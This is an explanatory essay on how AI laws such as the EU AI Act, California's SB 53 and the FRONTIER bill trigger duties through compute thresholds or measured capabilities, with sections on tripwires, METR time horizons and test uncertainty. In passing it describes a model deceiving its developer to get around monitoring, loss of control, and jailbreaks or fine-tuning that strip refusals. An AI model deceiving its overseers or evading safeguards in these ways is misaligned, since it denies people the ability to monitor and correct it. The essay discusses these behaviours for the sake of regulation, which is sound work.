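# AI obligations triggered by capabilities found after training

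## Rules based on predicted capability and rules based on measured capability

Governments have begun to legally require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them, guard them against theft, publish the test results and report accidents. Each of these duties needs a trigger, which is the condition that starts it. A predictive trigger depends on something people know or forecast before anyone measures what the model can do, most often the amount of computing power used to train it. A measured trigger depends on evidence of what the model can do, which may come from tests, ordinary use or an incident. Most of the laws described below combine the two, using computing power to decide which developers they cover and findings about the model to decide some of what those developers must do.

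### One model, from planning to later use

In the European Union, a developer planning a large training run may have to notify the European Commission before there is a model whose capabilities can be measured. The EU AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities." *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by Paul, Weiss, explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this class once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Commission's *Article 52* procedure, the developer must give notice within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. In guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission expects notice at the planning stage because large training runs need computing resources set aside well in advance.

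California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of very large models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds are also predictive triggers, since neither is evidence that a model has any particular ability.

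Then testers find that the model is unusually good at, say, breaking into computer networks. A rule based on measured capability can now apply. SB 53 requires the large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the protections it applies in response, and then to comply with that framework. The law itself doesn't set a threshold for hacking ability, so the finding can start a legal duty, but the developer chooses the threshold at which it does.

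For some weeks the company uses the model only in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. California also gives the company 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". One would occur if the model deceived the company to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes much the same duties but allows only 72 hours for the report. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

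Releasing the model also requires the developer to publish a report on it by the release date, whatever the tests showed. The report must include summaries of the developer's risk assessments. A measured trigger could also operate just before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which companies may volunteer their models for government review 30 days before full release. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that the review assesses "advanced cyber capabilities" to determine when the government could designate a model as covered. Coverage under the order therefore follows measurement, the reverse of the sequence in the state laws.

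Six months later, the developer has trained the same model further, customers have connected it to their own software, and it is doing things its testers never tried. SB 53 requires a new public report for a substantially modified version, and a new incident starts a new reporting deadline. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create federal audits, incident reports and emergency orders while limiting the states' power to impose their own rules. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model already in use.

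### The six parts of a triggered duty

Each of these duties has the same six parts, which a drafter has to specify. The table lists the parts for one duty triggered by predicted capability and two triggered by measured capability. The entries for the federal bill follow the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Part | Notifying the EU of a large training run | Reporting an incident in New York | Emergency order under the FRONTIER bill |
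|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Training compute | Harm, theft of the model, loss of control, or deception by the model | Catastrophic risk from the model |
| How it is measured | The developer's count or forecast of operations | Facts the developer learns | A written finding by the Secretary of Commerce, or a preliminary determination for a provisional order |
| Level | 10²⁵ operations | Varies: death or injury for theft and loss of control, "materially increased" catastrophic risk for deception | The risk is present or impending |
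| Duty | Notify the Commission | Report to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Stop or restrict development, release or internal use |
| Deadline | Two weeks | 72 hours | Set by the order, which lapses after 45 days if provisional and 90 if final, unless renewed |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State Attorney General | Secretary of Commerce |

Changing only a rule's threshold can matter more than it seems to. The state laws count loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER bill would count any loss of control. The lower threshold would also capture near misses, and reports of those are presumably more useful for preventing a first disaster.

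Compute is a rough proxy for capability, but it is popular for deciding which developers a law covers, largely because it is easier to measure. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. These definitions should aim to let developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, keep that determination simple, and allow outsiders to verify it. A capability test does poorly on all three criteria. Nobody can run it before the model exists, the result depends on who runs it and how hard they try, and outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to repeat it.

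### Why a finished model can still surprise its developer

A capability is something a model can do under conditions that someone could realistically arrange, even if the model doesn't do it when an ordinary user asks. An evaluation is a structured test for a capability. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance by rewording the request, connecting the model to tools, training it further or giving it more computing time.

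"Finished" usually means only that the main training run is over. The developer then changes the model further in post-training, through fine-tuning, which trains it on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. A model can also become more capable without being changed. Users can increase its inference compute, the computing power spent on running it, by letting it reason for longer or by collecting many attempts and keeping the best. They can also give it tools. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which people quickly adapted to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments.

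A model can also have an ability from the start that nobody has noticed. Developers train models on enormous amounts of data, rather than programming each ability, and find out afterwards what the models have learned. Bengio and colleagues write that people often discover unforeseen capabilities only after release. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide an ability but doesn't remove it. Users have repeatedly found patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") that get round refusals, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove the refusals by further training.

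Abilities that a model gains after its original training pose a different problem for lawmakers than abilities it always had but nobody noticed. When a developer retrains a model or adds a feature, a rule can use that action as a trigger. The FRONTIER bill, for instance, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, that makes a risk assessment necessary. When a user discovers an ability that was there from the start, the developer has done nothing new to trigger such a rule, so the law can catch the ability only through repeated testing or a duty to report incidents.

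Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may pass a test because it has memorized similar problems from its training data, then fail on a new one. Missing a dangerous capability is the more worrying error for safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that an evaluation can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They propose a safety margin, so that the duty starts below the level of capability that would be dangerous, and the margin shrinks as tests improve. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* applies the same idea in two steps, with limited testing for models below an "early-warning" threshold and much more rigorous assurance above it.

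### If-then commitments

AI companies brought the measured trigger into AI policy. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky on what they called responsible scaling policies, and late that year the first companies published such policies. Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if the model scored medium or lower after protections, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The companies called most of these policies preliminary and explained little about how they had chosen the levels.

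In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for governments to adopt policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect without new legislation if progress is fast, and relax if it slows. Until such regulation was ready, they asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, which state the specific safety measures a company will take if specific dangerous capabilities are found.

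Karnofsky gave an example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It addresses the risk that a model could substitute for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to build one. He starts with a tripwire, a measured trigger tied to one named dangerous capability, with the response fixed in advance. The capability here is coaching a malicious person, perhaps with a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests more than 10 percent as one reading of "substantial". If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can meet these conditions,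 it should not release the model or even keep it. The example has five of the six parts listed in the table but lacks an enforcer, and Karnofsky did not expect purely voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

The ideal test of whether a model had reached the tripwire would give novices the model and basic equipment, then compare their success rate in making the weapon with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory could approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this would take considerable time and money. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of the model, note where the novices most needed help, and turn those moments into quick automated questions. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, was to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

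A model that fails the quiz is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because plenty of people who can answer the questions would be no use in a laboratory. A second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), therefore proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the test could be whether the model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passes, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the dangerous capability may well be present.

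The same paper sets out what makes a good tripwire. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, potential damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, and protections hard enough to build that they need preparing early. It must be possible to design a limit eval from the description, and the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Six candidates met these tests in his view:

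- coaching a novice to make a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state of moderate means toward far more damaging weapons of that kind
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for its effect
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

Karnofsky acknowledged that the method does not suit every kind of harm. When harm accumulates through many small incidents, it is not obvious where to set a tripwire, and he thought it might be better to notice such harms and react to them.

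### The evidence dilemma

In 2024, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the tripwires people had proposed. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, could describe models that had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast that an early response risks entrenching ineffective policies, while a late one could leave society exposed to serious harm. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the state's June 2025 policy report had already used the phrase for the difficulty of governing a technology without much scientific evidence about it. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as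 a way to ease the dilemma, because the disclosures it requires produce evidence for later rules.

Predictive triggers can put protections in place before a dangerous model exists, but they will also impose some duties on models that turn out to be harmless and miss dangerous models that took too little compute to trigger them. With a measured trigger, lawmakers settle the response now and later evidence determines whether it ever takes effect. This is why Karnofsky thought people who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who never expect it could agree on the same commitment, since the skeptics would expect it to require little more than testing.

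A rule based on measured capability depends on the tests. If a test misses the capability, the duty never starts, and outsiders can't distinguish the model from a safe one. Bengio and colleagues did not think governments should accept negative test results as proof of safety. They wanted developers of the most powerful systems to bear the burden of showing, through a structured argument open to challenge, that the risks stay within limits the government has set. A developer would have to make that argument even if every test had come back negative.

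## Compute thresholds and forecasts as triggers set before training

A compute threshold triggers a duty whether or not anyone has found a dangerous ability, so the duty applies even if tests miss one. The regulator needs only the number of arithmetic operations that training has used or will use, but that number doesn't show what the model has learned. How well a threshold works therefore depends on how closely abilities correspond to training compute and how easily developers can get the same abilities with less compute.

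### How to count training operations

Most of the operations are multiplications and additions, and engineers call them floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual type,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

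6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²²

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes a chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in nearly eight months.

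The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The rule excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the computing used to train another model from which this one learns. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgment. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith for a run that takes slightly more than 10²⁵.

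### What crossing the threshold starts

In the EU, the developer estimates a model's training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in development or use, because the Commission treats the developer's later training as part of the same model.

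The Act then classifies the model as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

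A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark scores or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as grounds for exemption. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models of the day, the level of capability needed to remain classified rises over time. That is an odd standard for a safety rule, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears. The Commission can also designate individual models, which could include some below the threshold.

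In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must produce the release and incident reports, whatever its size. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids these developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only those above the revenue threshold must have a safety framework.

The FRONTIER bill also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but its requirements depend on a developer's spending as well as its revenue. A developer would need a framework and a yearly audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months. A heavily funded start-up with few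 customers could therefore have duties under the bill that it would not have in California.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) acknowledges that tying duties to capabilities would be more direct. It still defends compute thresholds, because by the time anyone discovers a capability, someone may already have stolen the model or used it to cause harm.

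*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, gives further practical reasons to use compute thresholds. Nobody can train a model without compute, and developers can measure it objectively. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Belfield expected regulation of the largest training runs to involve only five to ten companies. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and don't treat it as a measure of danger.

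Supporters also say that outsiders can check compute, though so far data centers have been easier to check than training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a data center large enough for frontier training cannot be hidden, because grid monitoring and satellite images would reveal its electricity use and size. A developer might instead spread the training over many smaller sites. The paper recommends registering computing clusters above a certain speed or memory capacity, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

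*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU and American thresholds have relied on figures that developers report themselves. No government has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or to find training runs that a developer has left out. A satellite image can't show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. Compute is still easier to audit than capability, since an auditor could compare a developer's figure with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

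### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

The argument that more compute means more danger has two steps. The first is that more compute reliably lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Scaling laws describe this relationship and have held up well. The second is that lower loss makes a model better at practical tasks, such as answering exam questions or finding flaws in software, but this relationship is looser. For example, Pistillo and colleagues note that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped.

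Researchers used to argue about whether such "emergent" abilities really appeared suddenly. Skeptics said the jumps came from scoring methods that gave no credit for nearly right answers. Because a cyberattack that nearly works does little harm, this dispute matters less to a regulator than how often anyone can predict performance at a particular task from smaller models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to answer it by re-examining the results of an earlier project that had tested language models on 46 tasks. For each task they asked whether scores closely followed a simple curve,

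y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where y is the score, x is a measure of prediction error closely related to loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. If scores follow such a curve, researchers can extend it to estimate how a larger model will do. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved in this predictable way. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was too noisy to follow, showed no trend, or stayed flat before shooting up.

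Small changes in method could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On a test of everyday common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other. The projects shared some training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing only the text used to measure prediction error could reverse which set of training data looked better.

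The 39 percent comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. The models in the second project had no more than a billion parameters, far fewer than the models these laws are meant for. Some of the irregularity was an artifact of the models tested. One reading test seemed to have no trend in the second project because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make prediction more reliable.

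A compute threshold can still work despite this finding, because it requires only that models above the threshold tend to be more dangerous than models below it. The finding is a bigger problem when a developer has to predict whether or when a model will gain a specific ability. The EU allows such predictions as evidence when a developer contests its classification, since the developer may base forecast scores on scaling analyses. The Commission should ask whether the developer's own smaller models followed a trend on the same tasks.

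### How capability escapes the count

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. Pistillo and colleagues cite somewhat old research which found that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 16 in three years. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take about 6 × 10²⁴, below both the American and EU thresholds.

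*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute used to train developers' largest models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, and it misses efficient ones that can do what the largest models did a few years earlier.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also describes four ways developers can reduce the training compute used for a particular model. The paper was written before California passed SB 53 and the Commission published its guidelines, which address some of these methods but not others.

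| Route | Estimated effect | EU guidelines | SB 53 and FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model | Performance rises about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Counts | Counts |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The existing model's training does not count, but private data it generates does | No explicit rule |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% less training compute | The smaller model's training counts | Probably counts, as a modification |
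| Using more inference compute | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | Does not count | Does not count |

These estimates are rough, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings. The 2 percent for fine-tuning could also be falsely reassuring, because it describes general performance, and fine-tuning on a narrow subject can improve a model a great deal at that subject. Pistillo and Villalobos show this with Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on mathematics using less than a tenth of the original training compute. Since a tripwire concerns one dangerous ability, a developer could reach it with fine-tuning that barely changes total training compute.

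Learning from an existing model usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model benefits from the stronger model's training without repeating it. The Commission excludes that training from the new model's compute count, which makes the count easier, especially when another company owns the stronger model and keeps its compute secret. As a result, a developer could distill a model that comes close to the abilities of one trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP and not have to notify the Commission.

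Inference compute is different because it involves no further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could make many attempts. Each answer would then take much more compute to produce. That would be a serious disadvantage for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps not for someone who needs a single working cyberattack.

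Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, compares the EU Act, the British government's non-binding code and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. None of the three attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison leaves out SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill, whose compute thresholds do not include inference either. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closest to an exception. It lists inference compute among the measures a developer can use to decide when to run additional, lighter tests.

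This gap became more important as developers changed how they improve their models. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the main training run would become less effective if developers got more of their gains from "reasoning" when a model is run. A year later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cited the compute spent on that run as an example of a proxy that can fail, because reinforcement learning and inference had both grown in importance. The Commission, SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill all count reinforcement learning as training, so they handle it better than Caputo's warning might suggest.

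Adding inference to the total would be much harder. When a developer finishes training, nobody knows how much computing users will devote to a single problem. The company running the model may not be the one that trained it, and people can run openly released models on their own hardware. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how models are run and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

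### A threshold that can only rise

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10²⁶ compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to increase them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

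The criteria in the same clause don't fit this limit very well. They call for thresholds that cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and that take account of progress in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware would bring more ordinary developers over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms would make dangerous abilities possible with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but would have to ask Congress to lower it.

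One reasonable argument for the restriction is that it assures small companies that an agency won't extend the law to them, and leaves any expansion to elected representatives. Another is that dangerous abilities may appear first in the largest models, which the law would already cover. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that experience with those models could give others time to prepare safety practices and defenses before the abilities spread. But this works only if people use the time well, and the bill wouldn't require the developer of a later, smaller model to adopt the first developer's protections.

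The bill's definitions make the problem worse. They limit "catastrophic risk" to risks from frontier models, meaning models above the compute threshold, and the duty to report incidents also covers only frontier models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could turn out to be very good at attacking computer networks without triggering an incident report. An emergency order apparently couldn't cover it either, because such an order requires a finding of catastrophic risk. In effect, the measured triggers apply only to models that have already met the predictive one. California's law has a similar limit, although it encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

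Other laws leave more room for correction. The European Commission may adjust its threshold, add benchmarks or other indicators, and designate individual models. Each year, California's Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering the state's threshold, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to adopt any change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value if necessary.

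An earlier California bill, SB 1047, briefly contained a compute threshold that would have fallen as algorithms improved, without any action by a regulator. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Developers would have had to predict benchmark performance to learn whether the law applied to them. The final version dropped this automatic adjustment, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, questioning whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later, California enacted SB 53 with the same figure of 10²⁶.

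*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside a more direct measure of risk. It suggests investigating thresholds that depend on both compute and test results. Such a rule could keep the early warning that compute provides and let regulators include efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, provided that somebody tests those models.

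### A forecast inside a measured system

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, uses both measurement and prediction. A developer that signs the Code defines tiers for its models' serious risks and describes the protections each tier would require. Reaching a tier is a measured trigger, but Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

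The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers, but the developer has to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast doesn't trigger any of the next tier's protections. It mainly helps developers plan slow work, such as building security strong enough to stop a well-funded thief. A developer that starts this work only when its model reaches the tier may have to choose between delaying the model and going ahead without adequate protection.

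The compute threshold also affects when the regulator receives this forecast. The developer has to finalize its framework, including the forecast, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. It then has five business days to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Because planned training compute can trigger the notification, the AI Office can receive a forecast about specific dangers while the model is still in training.

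Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that a developer will often be wrong if it makes this forecast by simply extending a curve for one ability. A range reflects the uncertainty better, but a very wide one is little help in planning security, and Measure 1.1 sets no standard of accuracy. Perhaps the best check is to compare each estimate with what happens later and with other developers' estimates. If a company's models keep reaching tiers earlier than it predicted, the AI Office has reason to doubt the company's assurances that the next set of protections will be ready in time.

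Samwald and colleagues also include ways to correct the forecast. A developer has to reassess its framework every year, looking 12 months ahead, and sooner if it has reason to think a model's capabilities have changed materially or are about to. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance when training compute reaches a certain level or more users gain access. If a dangerous ability appears earlier than forecast, those tests may be the developer's best chance of noticing it before release.

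## Turning a measured capability into a legal trigger

Before the discovery of a dangerous ability can trigger a legal duty, drafters must decide what testers look for, how hard they try to find it, which score matters, how sure they must be of that score, and what the developer must do next and by when. These choices depend on one another. For example, a threshold of 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks would mean little unless the law also specified which tasks to use and how much effort testers must make.

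### From a harm to a test

Drafting starts with the harm, because a rule about "dangerous capabilities" in general gives testers nothing to build. The EU's Code of Practice names four harms that every developer signing it must assess:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
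- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Samwald and colleagues describe the harm from weapons and cyberattacks partly as making it much easier for malicious people to get started. That wording suggests the comparison Karnofsky described, between novices with the model and novices without it.

Nobody can measure a harm before it happens, so the next step is to choose a capability that leads to it. An attack on a hospital's computers involves finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and carrying out the operation. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says in a one-page summary of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity that AI can now do all three with little human help. A drafter could tie the trigger to any of them. Finding flaws is the easiest to test, but defenders need that ability too, so a trigger based on it would cover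 many useful models. Carrying out a whole operation is closer to the harm, but a test for it takes longer to build and run.

Some harms depend on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. A model that could deceive its developer but never does is less of a problem than one that often does. The Code calls such tendencies propensities and lets developers include them when defining levels of risk, but it requires the levels to be based on capabilities. This seems right for a legal trigger, because testers can try to bring out a capability, whereas a propensity may appear only in circumstances they didn't think to create.

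The capability also has to be one that people can score consistently. Software can check whether a program works, but much important work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which METR, the nonprofit evaluator, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although they rated newer models "borderline above the bar". A court would have trouble applying a legal duty that depended on such a grade.

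Tasks that software can check avoid the problem but introduce a bias, because they are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, and developers' models have therefore improved at them especially fast. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore good evidence of hacking ability but weaker evidence of, say, the ability to plan a biological attack.

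### How hard the testers must try

The Code sets two minimums for elicitation. Testers must match the skill and effort of the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. They also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals would otherwise lower the score. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

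The Code requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation. That phrase will stay current longer than a fixed list of methods would, but two competent teams could read it differently. A law could also set a testing budget, and the Code already has a possible model for one in its rules on protecting models from theft. Those rules describe an attacker about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack tools. A law could give testers comparable resources, but 20 business days is much less than several months, and real attackers keep learning after the test ends. A budget also can't stop a developer from testing badly on purpose.

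### Time horizons as a legal measure

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to express an AI capability in a unit that legislators would understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

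To estimate the horizon, METR pays software engineers to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model typically attempts every task eight times. METR then fits a curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (T / h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, p is one half.

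METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A drafter who uses this measure has to specify a reliability level. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and a little over one hour at 80 percent. The one-hour figure is more relevant to a customer who needs dependable work, but the 12-hour figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed and needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will work. A law about cyberattacks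 might therefore reasonably use a reliability well below 50 percent.

The measured horizon also depends on how it is calculated. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. Leaving out tasks whose details were public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because removing the odd failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Such an effect is a nuisance in research but would be a serious defect in a law, since a developer could move away from the threshold by making its model better.

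The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29 percent of METR's 228 tasks lacked valid measured times, so METR used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a threshold near the frontier. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks (METR, 2026).

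A legal definition would therefore have to specify the task set, the reliability level, the version of the formula, and what happens when the estimate is very uncertain.

### What counts as proof

Suppose a law sets its threshold at passing 40 percent of a set of tasks, and a model passes 18 out of 50, or 36 percent. Testers could have chosen many other tasks, and on a different 50 the model might have passed 15 or 22.

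A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method for pass rates is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.36 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 24 to 50 percent. The threshold is inside it, so the test has neither shown that the model has crossed the threshold nor ruled it out.

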